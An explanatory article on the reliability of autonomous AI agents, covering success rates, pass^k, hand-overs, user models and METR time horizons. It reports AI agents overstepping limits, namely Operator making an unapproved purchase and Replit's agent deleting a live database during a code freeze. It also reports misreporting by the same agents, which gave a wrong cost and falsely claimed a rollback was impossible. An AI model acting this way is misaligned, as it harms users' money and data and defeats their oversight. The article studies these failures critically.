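# Reliability of Autonomous AI Agents: Consistent Accuracy, Knowing When to Defer, and User Trust

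## What reliability means for an agent that acts by itself

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, that it uses to pursue a goal over several steps. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent asked to renew a car insurance policy opens the insurer's site, compares the terms, fills in the form and pays. The user specifies the result and the agent chooses the steps, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists as a common trait of such systems. Reliability is the degree to which people can count on the agent to do this correctly and consistently when nobody supervises each step. Ordinary error and misjudgement undermine it. Attacks, in which an outsider plants false instructions where an agent will read them, are a separate problem for computer security.

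A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and the *success rate* is the share of runs that end with the task done correctly. Developers usually measure success rates on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. OpenAI's Operator, for example, is an agent that reads screenshots of web pages and controls a cursor and keyboard. In OpenAI's own tests at the launch in January 2025, the underlying model succeeded on 87% of tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, and on 38.1% in OSWorld, which includes desktop software, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*. Success rates don't show what happens in the runs that fail, and two incidents in 2025 show how much that can matter.

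### Two failures of 2025

That February, newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered," as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He gave it his logins for grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, and Operator moved on to Instacart, where it bought eggs for $13.19. Delivery, tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, which Operator later reported as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for approval before any purchase, but it did not ask Fowler, who had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase from a credit card alert on his phone. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

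OpenAI had measured this kind of failure before the launch. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model, tested without safeguards on 100 prompts that resemble everyday use, made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then added confirmations before consequential actions. On 607 further tasks, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for a confirmation. Fowler's egg purchase was the kind of failure that made up the other 8%. If that rate held in daily life, someone who had Operator buy one thing a week would get about four unapproved purchases a year.

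The second incident did more damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, when nothing on the live system should change. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that his instructions also required the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) puts the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier state would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion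 and called it unacceptable. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which press reports dwelt on, is poor evidence about the cause because the agent generated it afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions.

### Two agents with the same success rate

A benchmark would count the loss of a database as one failed run, the same as a formatting error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite both incidents and object to the average for this reason. Their second objection concerns how the failures are distributed.

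Suppose two agents each process 1,000 invoices a month with a success rate of 90%. The first fails on all 100 foreign-currency invoices and gets the rest right. The second also fails on 100, but with no pattern anyone can find. A clerk needs ten minutes to process an invoice and four to check one. With the first agent, the firm sends the foreign-currency invoices to the clerk, who spends about 17 hours on them, and nobody needs to check the other 900. With the second, the clerk has to check all 1,000 and redo the bad ones, which takes about 83 hours. Checking only half would save time but let roughly 50 errors through. Processing everything by hand would take 167 hours, so the second agent still saves labour, but far less than the first.

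Only the first agent allows people to divide the work, and only if someone can recognise the difficult cases beforehand. An agent might fail on the same 100 invoices every month for reasons that nobody understands. Repeated trials would identify those invoices but would not help predict which new ones the agent will get wrong. If the agent's stated confidence is reliably lower on the runs that fail, the firm can sort invoices by confidence instead of by currency.

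### Three abilities

To be reliable in this wider sense, an agent has to do its tasks correctly every time, recognise when a person should decide or supply something, and know its user well enough to do what that user wants. It could fail at any of these three things when given the request "Book me a flight to Portland for next Thursday's conference."

Suppose first that the calendar lists the conference in Portland, Oregon, and that the user has no unusual wishes. The agent has handled requests like this many times. On this run it selects Friday in the date field and pays. It had all the information it needed, so this was an execution error.

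Now suppose the calendar contains no conference, and nothing in the user's files settles whether the destination is Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine. This gap is a *blocker*, something missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the task that the agent cannot resolve without asking. An agent that picks Oregon and buys a non-refundable ticket has failed even if it guessed right, because it risked the user's money on a guess. An agent also fails if it has all the facts but buys the only remaining seat at three times the usual fare without asking, because that decision belongs to the user. Passing a question, a decision or a whole task to a person is called a *hand-over*.

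In a third version, the agent books the lowest fare to the right city on the right day, but the flight leaves at 5:40 in the morning and changes in Denver. Someone who didn't know the user would accept the booking. It is wrong for this user because she never flies before nine and always pays extra for direct flights. An agent's *user model* is what it stores or infers about one person's preferences, permissions, knowledge and habits. It can be as simple as a saved note. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes letting users save custom instructions, such as airline preferences for Booking.com. A user model can also help an agent notice the user's mistakes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised agents, gives the example of someone who asks about a train to Newark, New Jersey, while their calendar shows a flight from JFK in New York. A useful agent would point out the mismatch.

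The abilities depend on one another. Fowler found that Operator knew little about him and so kept pausing for information, which he considered one of its biggest limitations. A better user model would have spared him some of the questions. But even an agent that knows its user sometimes needs to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) contains tasks in which a user's preference depends on circumstances that the agent cannot see at the outset. To succeed, the agent has to recall the preference, notice that the deciding fact is missing, and then ask or look it up. Several failures can also occur in one real incident. Replit's agent acted without the approval it needed, disregarded a standing instruction from its user, and gave him false information about recovery.

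This three-part division is convenient, but it isn't based on a standard or a consensus. The closest published match is in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which separates productivity, proactivity and personalization. Productivity is the quality of the finished task. Proactivity is asking questions when a request is vague, and asking only those the user can answer with little effort. Personalization is following the user's preferences about the interaction, such as a preference for few questions. To test all three, Sun and colleagues rewrote precise tasks as vague ones and had language models play the users.

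Their results give some reason to think that the abilities are separate. On vague software requests, GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 55.8 out of 100 for productivity, 36.6 for proactivity and 13.0 for personalization. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, scored only 38.6 for productivity but 69.1 for personalization. When Sun and colleagues trained this second model on task success alone, its productivity rose to 56.8, but its proactivity barely changed and its personalization fell to 57.4. This evidence is limited because the users were simulated and their preferences concerned manners more than substance, so the test included nothing like the traveller who hates early flights. Productivity also differs from the first of the three abilities, since it measures the average quality of results and not whether repeated runs agree.

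Other researchers divide the subject differently. Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm. None of the four covers knowledge of the individual user, and the researchers leave an agent's ability to collaborate outside their scope, though they say it could be important. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues name reliability and adaptability as separate shortcomings of current systems. According to AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, reliability covers errors that build up over long tasks and answers that are confidently wrong, while adaptability covers learning on the job. That includes learning the nature and aims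 of a whole role, so it is broader than a user model, but it also includes much of what an agent would learn about its user.

### Trust as a response

User trust is the user's response to these three abilities, and it can rise or fall while the agent stays the same. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting an agent's work when it is right and checking or rejecting it when it is wrong. Fowler managed this on another errand, when Operator reported that it had found him an internet plan for $13 a month. He was paying $68 and thought the figure suspiciously low, so he looked at the page himself. Operator had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than his current one.

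Lemkin trusted his agent too much. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that he had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", yet still seemed positive about the product at the end of his eighth day with it. He discovered the deletion on the ninth. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage instead of relying on it. Users can also trust an agent too little. A traveller who repeats every search by hand before accepting a booking gains almost nothing from an agent, however good it is. The agent's own statements also affect trust. Rabanser and colleagues note that overconfidence leads users to accept output they should verify, and that too little confidence causes needless hand-overs.

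### Assistance and automation

An agent needs to be more reliable when its output takes effect without review (*automation*) than when a person reviews the output first and decides what to do with it (*assistance*). Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay on the same Princeton research, that assistance tools get a reliability "discount" because of this review.

Human review lowers the success rate an agent needs. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *r* the share of bad results that the reviewer catches. Errors then get through in (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of all runs. If *p* and *r* are both 90%, that is 1% of runs. Without the reviewer, *r* is zero, so the agent needs a 99% success rate to do equally well, which means failing one tenth as often. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the project's results, finds that moderate reliability may be enough where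 people review the output, but calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures "unacceptable" for automation.

The size of the discount depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Some systems use a second AI model as the reviewer, but a model can miss most errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and also judged whether plans were valid. As a judge, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, which puts *r* at about 16%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this figure should not be applied to current models, but anyone who replaces a human reviewer with a model has to measure *r* before relying on it.

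Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that when an agent does high-stakes work unattended, the pattern of its failures would stop mattering only at success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. At those rates, an agent would fail between 1 and 100 times in 100,000 runs, compared with 10,000 times at a 90% success rate. The range is their judgement, not a measured threshold, and a firm that can cheaply reverse a mistake could reasonably accept a lower success rate.

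Few products only assist or only automate. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which an agent can act: it may prepare material without presenting it, suggest something for review, or execute without further confirmation. Operator was designed to mix such levels. It searched the web freely, was supposed to stop before a purchase, required the user to stay and watch on certain sites such as email services, and refused banking transactions. Fowler left his desk when Operator was still supposed to ask him before buying anything. The confirmation request never appeared, and Operator completed a purchase he had not chosen to automate.

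Lemkin's freeze had a similar weakness, since it did not block the agent from changing the live data. Masad's remedies included automatically separating the development database from the live one and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Such barriers work even when the agent misjudges whether it needs permission, unlike an instruction to ask first.

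## Getting the same task right every time

Separate databases and planning modes limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't make an agent better at its task. The agent still has to do the task correctly every time it gets the same request. When a customer asks for a refund, a support agent might reply with a question on one run, check the customer's account first on another, and recommend passing the case to a person on a third. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use this example in *The Token Not Taken* to explain where such differences come from.

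### Why identical requests give different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, often by a random draw. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the decoder picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

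A different token usually changes the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. The agent's software carries out the model's output as an instruction and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. If one run begins by looking up the customer's account and another begins by asking a question, the two runs have different information from then on.

The random draw is the easiest of these causes to control. Computers generate the random numbers by formula from a starting value called the seed. A developer who fixes the seed, the model, its input and the numerical conditions will get the same output every time, but users of a commercial service can rarely fix the numerical conditions.

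Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by running four small models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, varying the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests the system processed together. In one pair of runs, the answers were identical up to a word where "know" was more probable than "have" in the first run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less probable in the second (46.64% to 46.65%), and they diverged from there.

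One of the models, with 7 billion parameters, was trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Calculating in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision removed nearly all of the variation. These models answered questions and did not act as agents, so the effect may differ in size for agents, but agents built on language models use the same kind of arithmetic.

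Commercial providers process many customers' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identifies this variation in size as the main reason that nearly all such services can give different answers to the same request. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding and can therefore change the answer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two ways providers could prevent this. One method keeps the calculation the same at every batch size but slows the service down, and the other limits the slowdown to the requests that need identical output.

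An agent's runs would still differ even if its model were perfectly repeatable, because its tools return different results over time. A flight sells out, a web page changes, or a service takes too long to respond and the agent's software tries again. The agent may also start by reading notes it stored on an earlier run. Developers can record and replay every tool's responses to help investigate a failure, but in use the agent has to get the task right under whatever conditions it meets.

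### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise how an agent does over repeated runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds. Researchers adopted it for code generation, where a program can try several solutions and keep one that passes its tests. *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where each customer gets only one run. When *k* = 1, both equal the success rate.

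To estimate them, a tester runs each task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula is one minus the share of groups of *k* runs that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

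Suppose an agent succeeds on 7 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 21 contain only successes, so pass^5 is 8.3%. Only three runs failed, so every group of five includes at least one success and pass@5 is 100%.

Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power is simpler and gives 17%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if a task has a true success rate of 50% and a tester runs it twice, both runs will succeed 25% of the time (the true pass^2), only one will succeed 50% of the time, and neither will succeed 25% of the time. Squaring the observed success rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these three cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for the correct weighted average of 25%.

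Two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. For example, Agent A might have a 70% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Number of runs (*k*) | Agent A, pass^k | Agent A, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k and pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 91% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 99.8% | 70% |
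| 10 | 3% | over 99.9% | 70% |

Agent A is useful where a wrong result is harmless and easy to spot. A programmer with a good set of tests can run it five times and will almost always get a working program. But someone who relies on it for a weekly payment will have about 16 failures a year and won't know in advance which weeks they will happen. Rerunning Agent B doesn't help, but a single trial shows whether it can do a task, so its user can divide the work as the firm with the foreign-currency invoices did. Real agents fall between the two, and pass^k gives a rough measure of where a particular agent falls.

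### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that develops customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following a hidden script. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. It succeeds if the database exactly matches the correct final state and its messages included the information the customer needed. The scripts are written to allow only one correct outcome, so a program can score each task however the conversation went.

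In 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of shop runs and 35.2% of airline runs. Its pass^8 for the shop, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of the same task, was below 25%. If every shop task had had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording.

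Comparing databases is quick and objective, but it misses violations that don't show up in the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. The tasks can also be faulty. Yao and colleagues traced four of the 40 failed runs they examined to typos or ambiguities in the customer's script. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, an expanded version released in 2026, includes corrections from outside users.

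Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the older tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, so researchers have added harder ones. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have to take some actions themselves, and agents did markedly worse when they had to guide the customers. *τ-Voice* moves the tasks to spoken conversation. A text agent with GPT-5 scored 85% on its 278 tasks, but voice agents scored only 31% to 51%, even with clear audio.

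τ-Banking, from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is the most informative successor for consistency. It is built around a fictional bank. The agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

At the launch in March 2026, the best agent used GPT-5.2 and had a success rate of 25.5%. It completed 9 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts, a pass^4 of 9.3%. Sierra later tested GPT-5.5, which had a success rate of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%, or 20 tasks. Dividing pass^4 by the success rate gives the chance that a success will be followed by three more on the same task. That chance rose from 36% to 55%, so after handling a request correctly, GPT-5.5 would still fail at least one of the next three attempts almost half the time.

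Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents each task needed, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on only 39.7% of runs and had a pass^4 of 26.8%.

More recent models do better on average. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. It gives each model a single score and no pass^k, so it doesn't show which is the most consistent. Their order could easily change if they were ranked by pass^k. In the March tests, GPT-5.2 had almost the same success rate with two methods of searching the documents, 25.5% and 24.7%. The method with the lower rate had the higher pass^4, at 13.4%, but the difference is four tasks and could be chance.

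### The same result by different routes

pass^k registers only whether each run succeeded. Two successful runs may have used different tools, in a different order, at different cost. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied these differences by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. That produced 1,140 records of runs, or traces. The tools were simulated and always gave the same response to the same input, so the variation came from the models and the services that ran them.

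Yagubyan measured how closely runs agreed in the sequence of tools they used and in the arguments, which are the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a date or a search phrase. To compare two sequences, he counted how many tools must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact, they differ by one step in three and score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The score for arguments is the share of details that two runs have in common.

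The tool sequences scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69, so the agents mostly followed the same procedure but with different arguments. Their final messages to the user were word-for-word identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so developers who test an agent by checking its exact wording will get false alarms. In 60% of the cases where two runs diverged, they first did so within two steps. Yagubyan concludes that a monitor could check just the first two tool calls. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so two steps often covered most of the run, and the result is weak evidence about agents that make hundreds of calls.

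He also found that runs with varying arguments were no less likely to be correct, and he calls this variation benign. That is plausible for these tasks, since many arguments were search phrases or the text of a message. It would be wrong to generalise from them, because an agent can choose the correct tool and still fail by getting one argument wrong, such as booking Friday instead of Thursday. In τ-bench, wrong arguments and wrong information given to the customer made up 55% of the GPT-4o failures that Yao and colleagues analysed.

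Differences in an agent's steps from one run to the next matter mainly when the steps change something. Most users don't care whether an agent compares three hotels alphabetically or by price, because reading a web page changes nothing. But an agent moving a traveller to a later flight might book the new seat before cancelling the old one on one run, and cancel first on another. Both runs have the same result if they finish, but if the connection fails between the two steps, the first leaves the traveller with two seats and the second leaves her with none.

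The order of steps can also determine whether the task succeeds. One τ-Banking customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to request the increase first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order she mentioned them. Taking the same steps each time also makes decisions easier to defend in an audit. A bank would struggle to explain why an agent checked one customer's income and not another's in otherwise identical cases, even if both customers got the right answer.

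Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public comparison of agents, also finds large differences in computing use between runs of the same task. Agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in how long they take. On τ-Banking, GPT-5.2 took roughly nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to achieve a comparable result. A customer waiting for a reply will notice the delay, and if an operator stops runs at a fixed time or budget, some slow runs that would have succeeded will fail.

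### Rewording a request

People seldom phrase a request the same way twice, so an agent also has to give the same result when only the wording changes. Yagubyan cites 2024 research by Sclar and colleagues, who found that superficial changes to a prompt's format could cause large swings in a model's performance. Agents still show this weakness. Princeton reports that they handle technical faults well, but that their sensitivity to paraphrase varies considerably from model to model.

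This limits what developers can gain by removing randomness. Suppose they fix the seed and all the other conditions for Agent A, which succeeds 70% of the time on every task. Each task will now always succeed or always fail when the request is repeated exactly, so pass^5 rises from 17% to about 70% and Agent A looks like Agent B. But its success rate is still 70%, and a customer who writes "I'd like my money back" instead of "Please refund me" gives the model a new input and may get a different outcome. A test that repeats one exact sentence would miss this. τ-bench catches some of it because the simulated customer phrases things differently on each run, but its pass^k then can't separate the effect of wording from other causes. To separate them, a tester would have to run each of several phrasings several times.

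Vague requests are a separate problem because the agent has to work out what the user wants. In Yagubyan's study, agreement on arguments was 0.52 for ambiguous tasks and 0.72 for the others, and agreement on tool sequences was 0.79 for ambiguous tasks and 0.89 for the others. He concludes that developers gain more from clarifying tasks than from changing models. However, the ambiguous tasks were not vaguer versions of the clear ones, so other differences between the tasks may have affected the results. Some of the variation was also not error, since a question like "What should I focus on this week?" has several reasonable answers. The model mattered too. On ambiguous tasks, agreement on tool sequences was 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B and above 0.80 with the other five models.

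### Consistent mistakes

An agent can also make the same mistake every time. In one τ-Banking task, a customer wants the highest interest rate on her savings. Some of the bank's documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take out a certain credit card, but another savings account pays more without a bonus. Many agents recommended the bonus. Running such an agent again would produce the same bad advice, and the repetition would make the advice look more trustworthy.

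Any measure that considers only agreement between runs scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For a task with success rate *p*, Princeton's tracker calculates the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², which is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when all of them succeed or all of them fail. pass^k avoids this problem by counting only successes, but it combines how often an agent succeeds with how consistent it is. A pass^5 of 17% could belong to Agent A or to an agent that always succeeds on 17% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

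Yagubyan answers the objection with evidence that consistent agents were right more often. He divided the combinations of model and task into two groups by how well their tool sequences agreed. Runs in the more consistent group were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% in the other. The association is useful but doesn't fully answer the objection, because about one run in ten in the consistent group was still wrong. Difficult tasks may also cause both variation and failure, in which case making an agent more consistent would not by itself make it more accurate. All six models were fairly old when the study appeared, and he tested them only at temperature one.

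A consistent mistake is easier to correct than an occasional one because people can reproduce it, find the cause and check that a change has fixed it. Until somebody notices it, though, it affects every case of its kind. An agent that always misreads a refund rule will treat every customer the rule covers wrongly, while one that misreads it on one run in ten will treat only some of them wrongly.

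pass@k helps to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If it is high and pass^k is low, the agent is able to do the task but doesn't do it dependably, and better checking or a second attempt may help. If pass@k stays near zero after many runs, either the agent lacks something it needs or the task itself is faulty. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked closely at those that it rarely or never completed, in case their own instructions were to blame.

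## Why long tasks demand far more accuracy per step

Repeating a task lowers the chance that every run succeeds, and the same arithmetic applies within a single run when the task has many steps. An agent that arranges a business trip has to read the calendar, compare flights, enter the passenger's details and pay, then do much of this again for the hotel. Suppose any mistake spoils the result and the steps are independent. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete them 90% of the time, it needs 99.895% accuracy per step, or about one mistake in 950 steps instead of one in 100.

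| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

By this calculation, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and a 90% chance of completing a 10-step task. At 99.5%, both lengths double. A half-point improvement looks trivial on a single-step test, so Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can make progress appear to slow down while agents are rapidly becoming able to do longer tasks.

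Real agents' accuracy varies during a task, and they sometimes repair their mistakes, but the formula assumes constant accuracy and no repairs.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an 86% chance.

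Accuracy per turn was therefore falling, and the researchers tested two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes already in it. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy had dropped by then even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length mattered. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

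Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that language models learn to produce the most probable continuation of a text, and a wrong answer is more probable after a series of wrong answers.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one reply. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models are more than a year old, and reasoning before acting is now common in agents, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was.

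Mistakes can still spread in other ways. An agent that misreads the date in an email may search for hotels, compare prices and pay without another error, yet still book a room for the wrong night. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the running-total task was much simpler than an agent's usual work, but they also found self-conditioning in simulated household tasks and online shopping.

### Repairing mistakes

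An agent that corrects its own mistakes can match one that makes far fewer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and corrects nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, rather than the 37% it would manage without corrections. Sinha and colleagues did not count repairs in their measure of whole-task performance, so it understates what an agent can do where errors are easy to undo.

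Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at adapting to mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined transcripts of about 60 runs, including 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model. Newer agents adapted much more often, whereas older ones tended to repeat actions that had failed. But agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. A programming agent sees an error message when its code crashes, while an agent booking travel may receive an ordinary confirmation after entering the wrong date.

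Asking a model to check its own work only partly helps. Self-conditioning persisted when Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their answers. Removing earlier turns from the model's input reduced it, but an agent may need those turns to know what it has already done. Some mistakes also can't be undone by the time the agent notices them, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket.

### METR's time horizon

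METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Counting steps makes tasks hard to compare, because one agent may write a program in a single action while another takes twenty. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of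 human time. In terms of the time itself, the curve is:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% success. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's human testers, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The testers had no prior knowledge of the project, so they probably took longer than an experienced employee would. METR is interested in work that nobody could easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task.

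### A constant rate of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the *hazard*. If it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

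success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32*h*, the 90% horizon is 0.15*h* and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*h*. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

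Ord used the model to estimate how long high reliability would take. In early 2025 the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about two years. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, but nobody has measured them.

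The 80% horizons are one way to check Ord's model. He took his figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

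| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Ratio of METR's 80% to 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

Ord considered the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to his prediction, given how noisy the data were. But the error is in the same direction for all three AI models. METR's original research also found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies they should be about three times shorter.

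### Why the 80% horizon is shorter than predicted

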